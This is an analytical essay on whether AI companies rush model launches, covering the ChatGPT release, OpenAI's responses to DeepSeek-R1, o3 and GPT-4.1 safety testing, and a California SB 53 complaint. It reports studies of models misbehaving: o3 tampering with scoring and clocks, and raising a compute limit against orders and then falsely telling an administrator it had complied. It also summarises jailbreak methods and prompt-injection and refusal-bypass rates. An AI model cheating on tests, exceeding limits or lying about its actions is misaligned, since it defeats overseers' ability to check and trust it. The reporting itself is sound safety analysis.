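The description of the capability tests mentions no deadline or shortage of time. One possible sign of haste is that OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 tasks in the test of attacks on web applications, because of technical trouble in setting up the other six. A team with more time might have fixed them, but running them would not have changed the outcome, because the model passed that test and received the "high" rating anyway.

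Other details suggest that the testers had time to repeat their work. In two of the simulated attacks, the model bypassed the intended problem by finding passwords or keys in a logging system that the testers had left exposed. OpenAI closed the gap and ran the attacks again. Outside testers at Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular each had a near-final version that OpenAI considered representative. That was better access than ARC had to GPT-4 in 2022 and 2023, though OpenAI does not say how many days they had.

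### The complaint under California's law

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of skipping a step. Since January 2026, the California law SB 53 has required large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and has forbidden misleading statements about whether they do. The law covers catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. A breach can bring fines in the millions of dollars (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

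OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards when a model has a high cyber risk, meant to stop the model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them, and had therefore broken its own rules and, by doing so, the law.

OpenAI answered that the rule applies only when a high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability, based on indirect tests and its experts' judgement. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model. It was confident that it had complied with the law.

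Critics rejected both parts of the answer. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the wording did not look ambiguous to him, and the Midas Project said that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the launch. The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led the world on benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI itself says it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

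The system card has evidence for both sides. OpenAI wrote that the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", which seems to conflict with its claim that the model had not shown long-range autonomy. Both can be true, since a model's autonomy can improve without reaching a level that matters. But Apollo also found that the model had strong abilities to sabotage AI research when told to, which is one of the things the disputed safeguards are meant to prevent, although it seldom deceived anyone unprompted.

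OpenAI also treated doubt inconsistently. It rated the model "high" for cyber risk because it could not rule the danger out, but it left out the extra safeguards even though it could not measure autonomy well enough to rule that out either. Applying the same caution to both would have meant adding the safeguards or waiting for a better test.

Nolan reported that the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so the complaint shows a disputed reading of the rules, not an established breach. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 before it passed. In August 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, the company said the law should go further, according to Fortune (2026).

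Even if the Midas Project was right about the safeguards, it did not show that OpenAI left them out because of Anthropic. OpenAI may have read its framework in the way that suited it, which it could have done without a rival. A message from a manager who refused to wait for the safeguards because of Opus 4.6 would make the link to Anthropic much stronger, but no such evidence is public.

### Does a shared date show a rush?

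Two firms can launch on the same date by chance, as well as because one hurried or held back a finished model for the right moment. Chance is a more likely explanation than it seems. If two firms each made ten notable releases a year on random working days, they would share a date about once every two and a half years, assuming about 250 working days a year. With four such firms there are six pairs, and some pair would share a date more than twice a year.

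The figures are only an illustration, and firms do not choose launch days at random. They avoid holidays and favour the middle of the week, which makes coincidences more common. They also watch each other, as OpenAI watched Google before launching GPT-4o.

OpenAI spent months working on safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, so its announcement was more likely held back or planned long in advance than made in a panic. To show that either launch on 5 February was rushed, we would need to know when OpenAI or Anthropic chose the date and which tests were unfinished at that point. Insiders supplied both facts for GPT-4o. The launches on 5 February should not count as rushed just because they happened on the same day.

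The strongest case for this view is therefore GPT-4o, but OpenAI also launched GPT-5.2 and the February model whose safeguards were disputed. OpenAI was within three months of a rival on seven of the eight dates compared earlier, whether or not it hurried. We therefore can't tell from these launches alone whether it rushed because it was level with rivals or because of something particular to the firm. To separate the two explanations, we would need examples of OpenAI launching carefully when it was clearly ahead, or of other firms rushing when they were level.

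## The view that leaders rush, and the release of ChatGPT

On one view, the leading firm is the one that rushes, because it has more to lose than firms further back if a rival reaches a new market first. Its customers might leave, and so might investors and staff who joined because it was winning. If it hears that a rival is about to launch, it can protect its position by launching sooner, even with a product it would have liked to improve.

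### Pre-emption and replacement

Economists have long argued over whether a company that dominates a market tries harder than an outsider to develop the next product. As an invented example, suppose that an established company earns $100 million a year, and that it and one challenger could each develop a better product.

| Who launches the new product | Established company earns | Challenger earns |
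|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 0 |
| The established company | 120 | 0 |
| The challenger | 40 | 50 |

Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that an established company has less reason to innovate than a challenger, because its new product partly replaces its old one. In the example, the established company would gain only 20 because it already earns 100, while the challenger would gain 50.

Richard Gilbert and David Newbery came to the opposite conclusion in 1982. They assumed that the challenger will get the new product unless the established company gets it first. The established company then earns 120 if it is first and 40 if it isn't, so being first is worth 80 to it and still only 50 to the challenger. The established company has more to gain because competition drives down prices, so two competing firms together earn less than one firm alone. The surprising part of their thesis, as Salant (1982)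 summarised it in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, is that a monopolist that is inefficient at research may still outspend rivals that are better at it.

The disagreement is about what would happen if the established company did nothing. If the company estimates the chance that the challenger is about to launch as p, being first is worth 20 + 60p to the company, which is more than the challenger's 50 only if p is above one half. A leader therefore has little reason to hurry if it sees no rival coming, but may have more reason than anyone if it has heard a convincing rumour of a launch.

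Both arguments are about how much a firm will spend to be first, not directly about safety. A rich leader could hire more engineers without cutting its safety tests. Safety suffers only when spending more can no longer speed up the work, for example in the last weeks before a launch. Gilbert and Newbery also had patents in mind, which keep rivals out by law. A chatbot launch may win users and attention, but a rival can still launch its own a month later.

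### From a shelved chatbot to a launch in two weeks

OpenAI probably had the largest lead of any firm in the period when it released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Its lead came from GPT-4, which it was still testing. ChatGPT, the product that made OpenAI famous, used the older GPT-3.5.

According to a Forbes article from February 2023, quoted by Willison (2025), Altman and his colleagues at OpenAI had shelved a general chatbot in autumn 2022 to work on tools for particular fields. They changed their minds in November, after those tools failed to catch on inside the company and image generators such as Stable Diffusion had set off a boom in AI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Forbes that none of the staff had been "that enamored" of the chatbot.

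OpenAI's executives spent an entire meeting on whether to release ChatGPT. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told CNBC that the company had few chips to spare and thought of itself mainly as a supplier to developers and businesses, according to OODA Loop's summary of the interview, *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap talks about ChatGPT launch, Dev Day*. Some at the meeting doubted that a chatbot was worth their time, but Altman favoured "just trying it".

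OpenAI launched ChatGPT about two weeks after Altman approved it, according to a New York Times report summarised by Business Insider. Lenny's Newsletter's *Inside ChatGPT*, which introduces an interview with Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, calls it a "10-day sprint". OpenAI used that time to turn a working chatbot into a public product. The model was older, and in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman recalled that the company had been paying about 200 people to test the chatbot before its release.

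The last days before the launch still sound hectic. On a podcast that OpenAI (2025) published, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, recalled that Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, asked the model ten hard questions the night before the launch and found perhaps five of the answers acceptable. By his account, the company had to decide that night whether to go ahead. At about the same time, the team dropped the name "Chat with GPT-3.5". It also launched without conversation history, although it expected users to want it, and this was the first feature they asked for.

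### Anthropic, and the other reasons

Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in November 2023 that rumours had spread inside OpenAI that Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, was developing a chatbot. Three people who had worked at OpenAI said that its leaders then told staff to launch a chatbot within weeks. Hao gave a similar account in her 2025 book, *Empire of AI*, but this is not independent confirmation. The New York Times had reported in February 2023 that some OpenAI executives feared rival companies would release a chatbot first, but it did not name the companies.

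The evidence about Anthropic therefore comes from several unnamed people, which puts it in the middle of the scale used for earlier launches. Named managers at OpenAI have given other reasons. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI wanted to test its systems for serving a chatbot to the public before it had to run GPT-4 on them. Chen and Turley said the team wanted feedback as quickly as possible, and that the approaching holidays pushed it to release something.

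These reasons could all be true, and none of them rules out that OpenAI was also worried about Anthropic. Wanting to learn from users is a reason to release a chatbot at some point, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI had to do it in two weeks. The holidays explain the date better, although a company with no rival in mind could have waited until January.

Brockman's explanation makes the launch sound more orderly than it probably was. If OpenAI needed a public trial of its systems before GPT-4, it is odd that the company had shelved the chatbot only weeks earlier. He was also speaking almost four years later, after the launch had proved a success. The systems failed under the demand, as the login page became a bottleneck and OpenAI ran out of chips and database connections. In the first weeks, ChatGPT was down so often that the company put up a page with a short poem about the failure.

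But hardly anyone at OpenAI expected ChatGPT to reach a million users in five days, as it did. The day before the launch, Brockman told staff to expect "no more than one tweet thread with 5k likes", according to Business Insider. Employees bet on how many users it would have in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to the Atlantic article, as quoted by Willison (2023).

These low expectations are evidence against the idea that OpenAI was defending a valuable market. A company that expects 100,000 users at most has little money at stake if a rival launches first. OpenAI may still have cared about prestige, or about the user data a rival would collect. Both motives are plausible, but weaker than the fear Gilbert and Newbery described.

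### What the board knew

Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board when ChatGPT was released, said on a podcast in May 2024 that the directors had not known about the launch beforehand. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said (Fortune, 2024). She repeated the claim under oath in a video deposition played in court in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, according to the Daily Journal.

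Another former director, Shivon Zilis, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so she was not a neutral witness. But her testimony matches what Toner said two years earlier.

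Toner's "we" must mean the outside directors, because Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were also on the board and knew about the launch. She is complaining that the people whose job was to supervise the company's managers heard about it from social media.

Altman told the court that he disagreed with testimony depicting him as dishonest, according to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026), but this general denial did not address the launch. Bret Taylor, who became OpenAI's chair after Toner left, had answered her podcast interview by citing a law firm's review of Altman's brief dismissal in 2023. The review found that the board had not dismissed him over worries about product safety or the pace of development, according to Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*. OpenAI did not publish the review, and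 Taylor's answer does not address whether Altman had told the board about ChatGPT. The jury later found for OpenAI, KTVU's *Live updates* reported, but it was judging Musk's claims about the company's charitable mission.

Toner's statement is therefore probably accurate. It is less clearly evidence of a rush, because no public rule required OpenAI's managers to consult the board before releasing a product. They may not have told the board because they were in a hurry, thought the launch was too small to mention, or, as Toner believes, disliked supervision.

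### Which signs of a rush are present

OpenAI did set an early date, as its leaders revived a shelved project and released it within weeks. Their debate on the last night before the release suggests that they could still have called it off, but they went ahead despite a score of about five out of ten. However, Sutskever seems to have been asking whether the chatbot was good enough to interest people, not whether it was dangerous.

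It is much less certain that OpenAI shortened its tests. GPT-4 was a new and much stronger model, so the six months OpenAI spent on it are the wrong comparison. GPT-3.5 had been available to developers for months, and people on OpenAI's podcast recalled that ChatGPT did no better than the existing model on tests of ability. Brockman did not say how long the 200 paid testers had with the chatbot or whether they looked for harmful behaviour.

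OpenAI's best defence, though a partial one, is that ChatGPT used an older model. Developers using GPT-3.5 had to build something with it first, whereas anyone could open ChatGPT and type, so the free chatbot reached far more people, including those with less skill. That can create new kinds of misuse even if the model has no new abilities. Hao and Warzel reported that some employees were uneasy about this because OpenAI had not finished its tools for monitoring how people used its products. Others at the company thought the model had been tested enough.

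Managers may also have skipped a step by leaving people out. According to the Atlantic passage quoted by Willison, besides the outside directors, many employees who were not directly involved, including some in safety roles, did not realise the launch had happened. This suggests that nobody asked the whole safety staff whether a public chatbot needed more preparation. It does not show that OpenAI left out a safety review, since staff working on other models might have had no part in one.

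OpenAI published no system card for ChatGPT, although it had published one for DALL-E 2 that April. It warned in its announcement that the chatbot could give false answers and sometimes follow harmful instructions. Altman called it "an early demo" and "very much a research release" in posts quoted by Willison (2025). OpenAI staff called it a "low-key research preview", a phrase they later printed on laptop stickers. This label accurately reflected what OpenAI expected, but it also gave the company a reason to skip some of the work it would have done for a product.

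ChatGPT therefore counts as a rushed product launch. The evidence of haste is fairly good, but the evidence that Anthropic caused it is weaker. OpenAI may also have hurried the safety work, but nobody has identified a test that it cut.

### Whether OpenAI knew it was ahead

Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI knew GPT-4 "clearly was going to change the world," and that this had been obvious from the first conversation with it. But he was comparing GPT-4 with OpenAI's own earlier models. OpenAI could not test the models that Google and Anthropic had kept private, so it could not be sure how far ahead it was.

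A lead in unreleased models also did not make OpenAI the leader in chatbots. In November 2022 it was about to release one built on GPT-3.5, while Anthropic already had one that it had chosen to hold back. If the rumours had reached OpenAI's leaders, they could reasonably have thought that the two companies were level in chatbots and that a few weeks would decide who released one first. According to the rival view, evenly matched firms will rush in this situation.

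The rival view also gains support from the fact that OpenAI took its time with GPT-4, where it had a real lead, and hurried the chatbot, where a competitor might have matched it. The greater danger of a new model may explain some of the difference, since GPT-4 needed more testing whatever Anthropic was doing. Someone who thinks that leaders rush could also reply that releasing an old model was an easy way to pre-empt a rival while keeping the best one for later. In that case, though, OpenAI hurried mainly because of the rumour about Anthropic, and a firm level with its rivals would have had the same reason to hurry if it had heard that rumour.

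OpenAI was also an unusual leader because it had no chatbot business to protect. Google, the leader in search, did have large profits at risk, and its behaviour fits both economic arguments in turn. While no rival had a popular chatbot, Google kept LaMDA to itself, as Arrow would have expected of a firm whose new product might replace its old one. After ChatGPT came out, Google hurried to release Bard, as Gilbert and Newbery would have expected of a firm that would otherwise lose the market to a rival. The profits a market leader has at risk may therefore explain its release decisions better than a lead in capability does.

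## How OpenAI and others responded to DeepSeek-R1

By January 2025 OpenAI had a business to protect. It sold access to o1, the most capable model on the market, and its nearest rival was more than six months behind. On 20 January the Chinese firm DeepSeek released R1, which cut OpenAI's lead to about two and a half months. If a challenger can make a leader rush, we would expect OpenAI to have launched models sooner or tested them less in the months that followed.

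### What DeepSeek released

R1 is a reasoning model, like o1. DeepSeek started from V3, a general model it had released in December 2024, and gave it many problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where software can check the answer. Training then reinforced the reasoning that had led to correct answers. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 solved 79.8% of problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, against 79.2% for o1. It scored somewhat lower than o1 on graduate-level science questions, 71.5% to 75.7%.

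DeepSeek charged developers $2.19 for a million tokens (pieces of words) of R1's output. OpenAI charged $60 for the same amount from o1, about 27 times as much. DeepSeek also let anyone download, alter or sell the model, so other companies could offer R1 from their own servers. OpenAI would have faced cheap competition even if DeepSeek had gone out of business.

Goldman (2025) reported in *DeepSeek just flipped the AI script in favor of open-source* that DeepSeek claimed R1 had cost far less to develop than its rivals and needed far fewer Nvidia chips. The figure people usually repeated, just under $6 million, covered only the final training run of V3 and left out research, failed attempts and the price of the chips.

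Alarm over R1 came a week after its release on 20 January. DeepSeek's chatbot became the most popular free app on Apple's App Store over the following weekend, according to The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’*. On Monday 27 January, technology and energy shares fell sharply, and Axios' *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models* (2025) reported that Meta was among those alarmed. R1's capabilities had not changed since its release. As with Google's reaction to ChatGPT, people seem to have been alarmed by the public's adoption of a rival's product.

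### The responses in order

The table lists the main responses up to April and what connects each of them to R1.

| Date in 2025 | Response | Evidence that R1 changed the date |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January | Altman promises to bring some releases forward | His own statement, though he named no product |
| Late January | Meta reportedly sets up teams to study DeepSeek | Unnamed sources, and no launch date involved |
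| 29 January | Alibaba releases Qwen2.5-Max | Timing alone |
| 31 January | OpenAI releases o3-mini | Almost none, since Altman had given the date before R1 |
| 2 February | OpenAI releases deep research to its highest-paying users | Timing and Altman's promise |
| 25 February | Reuters reports that DeepSeek is hurrying R1's successor | Unnamed sources |
| 14 April | OpenAI releases GPT-4.1 without a system card | None |
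| 16 April | OpenAI releases o3 | Weak, since o3 came later than OpenAI had planned before R1 |

### Altman's promise and o3-mini

In a post on the evening of 27 January, Altman called R1 impressive, particularly for its price. He said OpenAI would deliver much better models and added, "we will pull up some releases". He was publicly promising to bring launches forward in a post about a rival's model, and few launches in this period have such direct evidence of a motive.

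Altman didn't say which releases he meant. BGR guessed in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* that he meant o3, which OpenAI had already shown. He also had a strong reason to sound confident, because investors were selling shares in AI companies that day.

The first model to follow was o3-mini, a smaller and cheaper relative of o3, which OpenAI released on 31 January. OpenAI had planned the release before R1 came out. When it announced both models on 20 December 2024, it said that o3-mini would come out around the end of January and o3 shortly afterwards, and it invited outside safety researchers to apply to test them. On 17 January, three days before R1, Altman thanked those researchers and wrote that OpenAI had finalised o3-mini and would release it in about two weeks.

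On 23 January Altman announced that free ChatGPT users would also get o3-mini, although OpenAI had until then kept its reasoning models for paying customers. R1 may have prompted this change, since a free and capable competitor is an obvious reason to make it. Giving a model to more people can increase the harm it does, but this decision didn't shorten the testing, because OpenAI had already finished the version it was going to release.

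OpenAI delayed the full o3, which it had planned to release shortly after o3-mini. In February Altman said that there would be no separate o3 because OpenAI would build it into GPT-5. On 4 April he reversed this and said o3 would come out within a couple of weeks, explaining that combining everything in GPT-5 had proved harder than expected. BGR had expected OpenAI to bring o3 forward, but it arrived about ten weeks after o3-mini.

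### Deep research and its late system card

R1 is more likely to have brought forward the launch of deep research, OpenAI's tool for writing reports from web searches. The tool ran on an early version of o3, so when OpenAI released it on 2 February, customers could use a version of o3 73 days before the model itself came out. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) compared the tool with R1 and other models on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. R1 scored 9.4%, o1 9.1% and deep research 26.6%. The comparison favours deep research, which could search the web and run code during the test, but it would have reassured anyone worried that DeepSeek had caught up.

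OpenAI launched deep research on Sunday, 2 February. Sunday is an odd day for a launch, but OpenAI presented the product from Tokyo, where it was already Monday and Altman was attending a business event. Google had also released a research tool with the same name in December, so DeepSeek wasn't the only competitor OpenAI might have been responding to. Nobody has produced an earlier schedule for deep research, so we can't tell whether OpenAI moved the date.

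The system card for deep research appeared on 25 February, 23 days after the product. Nolan and Kahn cited this as an example of AI firms failing to keep their safety reports up to date with their releases. But OpenAI had planned the delay. At launch it sold deep research only to ChatGPT Pro subscribers, who paid $200 a month, and said it would publish the card when it extended access to the Plus plan. It did so. Willison (2025), in *25th February 2025*, noted that Plus users, who paid $20 a month, were getting the tool that same day.

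OpenAI took the view that it had to publish a system card for a wide release, but not for a release to Pro users. The commentary *We're in Deep Research* accepted that OpenAI ran its framework's safety tests before either kind of release, but complained that the company had in effect released o3 by stealth, well before the model was ready. The complaint has some force, because anyone with $200 could subscribe. The limit reduced the number of users but did not screen out people who meant harm.

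OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) says the company completed "rigorous safety testing" and governance reviews before the Pro launch, then used the time before the wider release for more human probing and automated tests. Outside red teamers had got past some of the model's refusals by role-playing or writing in Morse code. One had used deep research to find the communication channels of a group known for promoting violence.

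Some of the new work concerned prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions on a web page for the model to obey. Before OpenAI added its protections, the most effective attack worked in 5 of 27 attempts when the test included images. Afterwards it worked in 1 of 38. The card doesn't give the date of each test, so it is unclear how many of the protections Pro users had on the first day.

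Deep research was also the first model that OpenAI rated a "medium" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's rules allowed a release at that level, but the company published the evidence for the rating late, 23 days after customers began using the model. The launch may also have been early, but nobody has identified a safety test that OpenAI skipped.

### Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek itself

Other firms also reacted to R1, but there is less evidence about them. The Information reported in late January that Meta had set up four "war rooms" of engineers, some to work out how DeepSeek had trained and run its models so cheaply and others to apply the lessons to Llama. Studying a competitor's published methods is sensible and does not involve cutting safety tests. Meta had already been struggling with Llama 4 and postponed its launch at least twice, so the pressure did not immediately lead to an early release.

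Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Max on 29 January, the first day of the Lunar New Year, when most people in China are on holiday. Reuters took the timing as a sign of the pressure DeepSeek was putting on its Chinese competitors. That is plausible, but Alibaba could not have trained a large model in the nine days after R1's release, so at most it could have hurried the final checks and the announcement. Alibaba also compared its model with V3, DeepSeek's general model from December, rather than with R1. It may have been responding to the older model, or it may have wanted attention while Chinese AI was in the news.

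R1's success reportedly put DeepSeek under pressure to release a successor quickly. On 25 February Reuters reported, citing people familiar with the company, that DeepSeek had planned to release R2 in early May and now wanted it out as soon as possible. R2 did not appear in May, and on 28 May DeepSeek released an updated R1 instead. Later reports attributed the delay to its chief executive's dissatisfaction with R2 and difficulties with Chinese-made chips. If the first report was right, DeepSeek wanted to hurry but still would not release a model it thought too weak, though a delay over quality is little evidence of its attitude to safety.

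### The Financial Times report

The strongest accusation that OpenAI cut safety testing in this period came from the Financial Times on 11 April, five days before o3's release. Eight sources told the paper that staff and outside groups now had fewer resources and only days, instead of months, to assess new models. They said some testers had less than a week for o3.

Windows Central quoted a person testing o3 who called OpenAI's new approach "reckless" and said the company had tested more thoroughly when the technology mattered less. The tester attributed the change to demand, saying "because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster". Demand can add to competitive pressure, since customers who can't get a product from one firm may go to another, but a firm with no close rival would also want to sell a popular product sooner.

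Critics complained about the tests as well as the time allowed for them. Their main complaint was that OpenAI had promised to test specially fine-tuned versions of its models for misuse, but had done so only with older models. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* pointed out that such tests require specialised data and outside experts. In its safety report on o3-mini, OpenAI described a biological task that GPT-4o could do after this fine-tuning, but gave no equivalent result for the newer models, so outsiders could not know how o1 or o3-mini would have performed after the same training.

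A former member of OpenAI's technical staff also objected that the company often tested checkpoints and then released a different version. Even a perfect test of a checkpoint would miss abilities the model gained afterwards.

OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the models it released. It attributed the shorter tests to automation, and Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. But Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who had spoken about Microsoft's test in India, said that no law required firms to tell the public what their models could do and that all of them were in a rush, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

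Secondhand accounts of the Financial Times article disagree about which rivals OpenAI was racing. The Decoder and City AM both list Google, Meta and xAI. Windows Central names DeepSeek, as does Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Those two outlets probably added DeepSeek as background, because it had been widely discussed that winter. The newspaper's sources may never have mentioned DeepSeek, so the article is not proof that R1 led OpenAI to shorten its tests.

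### What the testers of o3 had

OpenAI published o3's system card on the day of the launch, and it partly confirms the newspaper's report. OpenAI (2025) wrote that METR, a non-profit that grew out of the ARC team that had tested GPT-4, worked on o3 and the smaller o4-mini for 15 days. The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI* gives the period as three weeks. Both figures may be right, since three working weeks contain 15 working days. Either way, METR had longer than the "less than a week" that other testers reported.

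METR nevertheless said in its report that it had evaluated o3 in a relatively short time and with only simple supporting software. It expected that the model would have performed better with more effort from the evaluators. METR had also tested earlier checkpoints, as the former employee complained, although OpenAI says it gave outside assessors both early checkpoints and the final release candidates.

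In just 15 days, METR found that o3 cheated in about 1% of its attempts, for example by tampering with the program that measured its results. When asked to make a piece of software run faster, it altered the scoring instead in 5 of 24 experiments, sometimes by changing the clock so that the software appeared to run almost instantly. METR did not think that o3 posed a significant risk of catastrophe. But a model that cheats on tests might also hide its abilities from testers, and METR said it could not reliably rule this out by looking at the model's answers.

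More days would have helped only partly with that. METR thought reliable detection would need access to the model's internal reasoning, and that testing a model only after training could give limited assurance. When METR examined GPT-5 that summer, an AI system reviewed the model's reasoning, and OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about whether the results could be misleading. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) called this "a big step forward". OpenAI had improved the access it gave, whether or not it also gave more time.

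Apollo Research also tested o3 and found that it schemed less than o1 in its tests but still sometimes deceived people. OpenAI's system card describes a case in which Apollo gave the model 100 computing credits and told it not to change the limit. The model raised the limit to 500, then told a system administrator that it had stayed within the original one. Pattern Labs, a security firm, found that o3 solved 16 of 19 easy hacking problems, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. The American and British government institutes also had early access. OpenAI used a wider set of testers than most firms did at the time, regardless of how long each test lasted.

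OpenAI staff ran tests throughout training and on several checkpoints, then ran a final set of automated tests on the versions they meant to release. They also tested "helpful-only" versions, trained without the usual refusals, which show what a user might get after defeating the safeguards. These tests don't fully answer the complaint about fine-tuning, because training a model on specialised data might teach it something new about viruses, which removing its refusals does not.

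The biology results show why this was a poor moment to save time. OpenAI concluded that o3 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, and that its models were "on the cusp" of giving meaningful help to novices, which would have put them in the "high" category. A model in that category needed a separate report showing that its safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI acknowledged that its results were a lower bound on what the model could do, and when a model is so close to a limit, even a small underestimate can put it in the wrong category.

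On a set of questions about people, o3 also invented facts 33% of the time, twice as often as o1. OpenAI released the model without first establishing why. It thought part of the reason was that o3 made more claims overall, both right and wrong, but said it would need more research to understand the cause.

On this evidence, o3 counts as a rushed launch. Eight people described hurried testing, OpenAI conceded that its tests had become shorter, and METR's account supports this. Automation reasonably explains some of the time saved. OpenAI had also been testing versions of o3 since at least deep research, so its staff had earlier work to build on. But automated tests can't replace the human experts and special training that the newspaper's sources said were missing.

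### GPT-4.1

Two days before o3, OpenAI released GPT-4.1, a model for software developers, without a system card. It had published safety reports for comparable models before. When CyberScoop asked about this for *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, a spokesperson pointed to OpenAI's new framework, which focuses on severe harms, and to a 2023 promise that didn't cover GPT-4.1 because it applied only to models more powerful than the best then available.

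That argument is reasonable for catastrophic risks, since a weaker model is unlikely to have dangerous abilities that a stronger one lacks, but it is less persuasive for everyday misuse. SplxAI, a firm that sells security testing, ran more than 1,000 simulated conversations with a financial-advice chatbot and found GPT-4.1 three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic or allow deliberate misuse. SplxAI had written the chatbot's instructions for GPT-4o, however, and got better results after its team spent four to five hours writing new ones that followed OpenAI's advice. A business that simply replaced one model with the other might not have known that it needed to rewrite its instructions.

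OpenAI published some of the missing results a month later, when it added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT* reported that the model scored 0.99 out of 1 on standard tests of refusing harmful requests, but only 0.23 on an academic test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. Developers choosing a model in April would have wanted to know about the low score. The model did better, scoring 0.96, against jailbreaks that people had written for OpenAI's own tests.

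Nothing links the missing system card for GPT-4.1 to DeepSeek, or even to a deadline. OpenAI treated the omission as a matter of policy, and even a company short of time could have published a few pages of scores it already had. With GPT-4.1, OpenAI narrowed its view of what it owed the public, and it might have done so without any rival.

### How much of this R1 caused

Given Altman's promise, R1 probably affected some of OpenAI's plans. At the end of January he also said on Reddit that OpenAI would keep less of a lead than in previous years. A company that expects its lead to shrink has reason to release good work sooner. The most plausible example is deep research, which OpenAI launched six days after the promise.

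The case for R1 as the cause of o3's short tests is much weaker. OpenAI had announced o3 a month before R1, then released it later than planned. Even before it announced o3, OpenAI had given outside testers unfinished models. ARC never had the final GPT-4, and METR had worked with an earlier checkpoint of o1. Another possible explanation is that Altman announced in April, only 12 days before the launch, that o3 would come out separately after all. Such a late change leaves testers short of time regardless of competition. If METR's work lasted 15 days, it must have begun before that announcement, so OpenAI was already preparing, but other testers may have started later.

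By April, DeepSeek was also no longer OpenAI's leading rival. xAI had released Grok 3 in February, Anthropic had released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Google had moved about seven weeks ahead of OpenAI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. If competition did shorten the tests, the pressure most likely came from these rivals, and OpenAI was acting as one of several level firms rather than as a leader defending its position.

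A schedule of the tests planned for o3, drawn up before 20 January, would settle much of this. If it allowed two months and OpenAI gave two weeks, R1 would at least be a possible reason for the shorter testing. For now, Altman's words support the view that leading firms rush, and the release date of deep research may support it too, but there is no proof that OpenAI cut any safety test because of DeepSeek.

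### DeepSeek's own safeguards

DeepSeek published much less about R1's safety than OpenAI did about o1 or o3. Its January 2025 paper described how it trained the model to be helpful and harmless, but gave no results from tests for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks and named no outside safety testers. DeepSeek added a fuller safety evaluation only in the version that *Nature* published that September, after reviewers asked for more detail. The company may have done more tests than it reported. Chinese rules also require firms to assess chatbots, largely for forbidden political content, before offering them to the public, and R1 refused many questions about Chinese politics.

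Researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania soon tested whether R1 would refuse harmful requests. They took 50 at random from a standard collection and used an automatic method to disguise them. R1 complied with all 50. Because the sample was small, the true rate could be a little lower, but probably not below 94%. R1 did much worse than o1-preview from OpenAI, the leader, which complied with 26%, but it was not far out of line with older models from richer firms. GPT-4o complied with 86% and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 96%.

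Later tests found a larger difference. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had tested o3 under an earlier name, tried a common jailbreak on DeepSeek's updated R1. The model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had said in February that R1 did worse than any other model in his company's test of whether it would give out dangerous biological information, though he did not think it was yet truly dangerous. Both had a clearer interest in the result than Cisco did, since the center's task included assessing foreign competitors and Amodei was arguing for limits on chip sales to China.

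These tests measure how easily a model can be made to comply with harmful requests, not how long its developer tested it, so DeepSeek could have known about the weakness and released R1 anyway. It also had less to gain from strong refusals than OpenAI did, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train the refusals out of it. Testing such a model for dangerous abilities is more useful than testing its refusals, and DeepSeek published no results from such tests when it released R1.

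DeepSeek therefore probably did less safety testing than OpenAI, but its position in the race may not be the reason. It was a small company, new to the frontier, in a country whose regulators cared most about other risks, and it had made none of the promises that OpenAI had made to the American and British governments. There is also no sign that it had tested earlier models more carefully than R1. R1 therefore does not count as a rushed launch by the test applied to OpenAI's o3 that spring, which was rushed because OpenAI fell short of its own, higher standards.

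## The view that the firm matters more than its position

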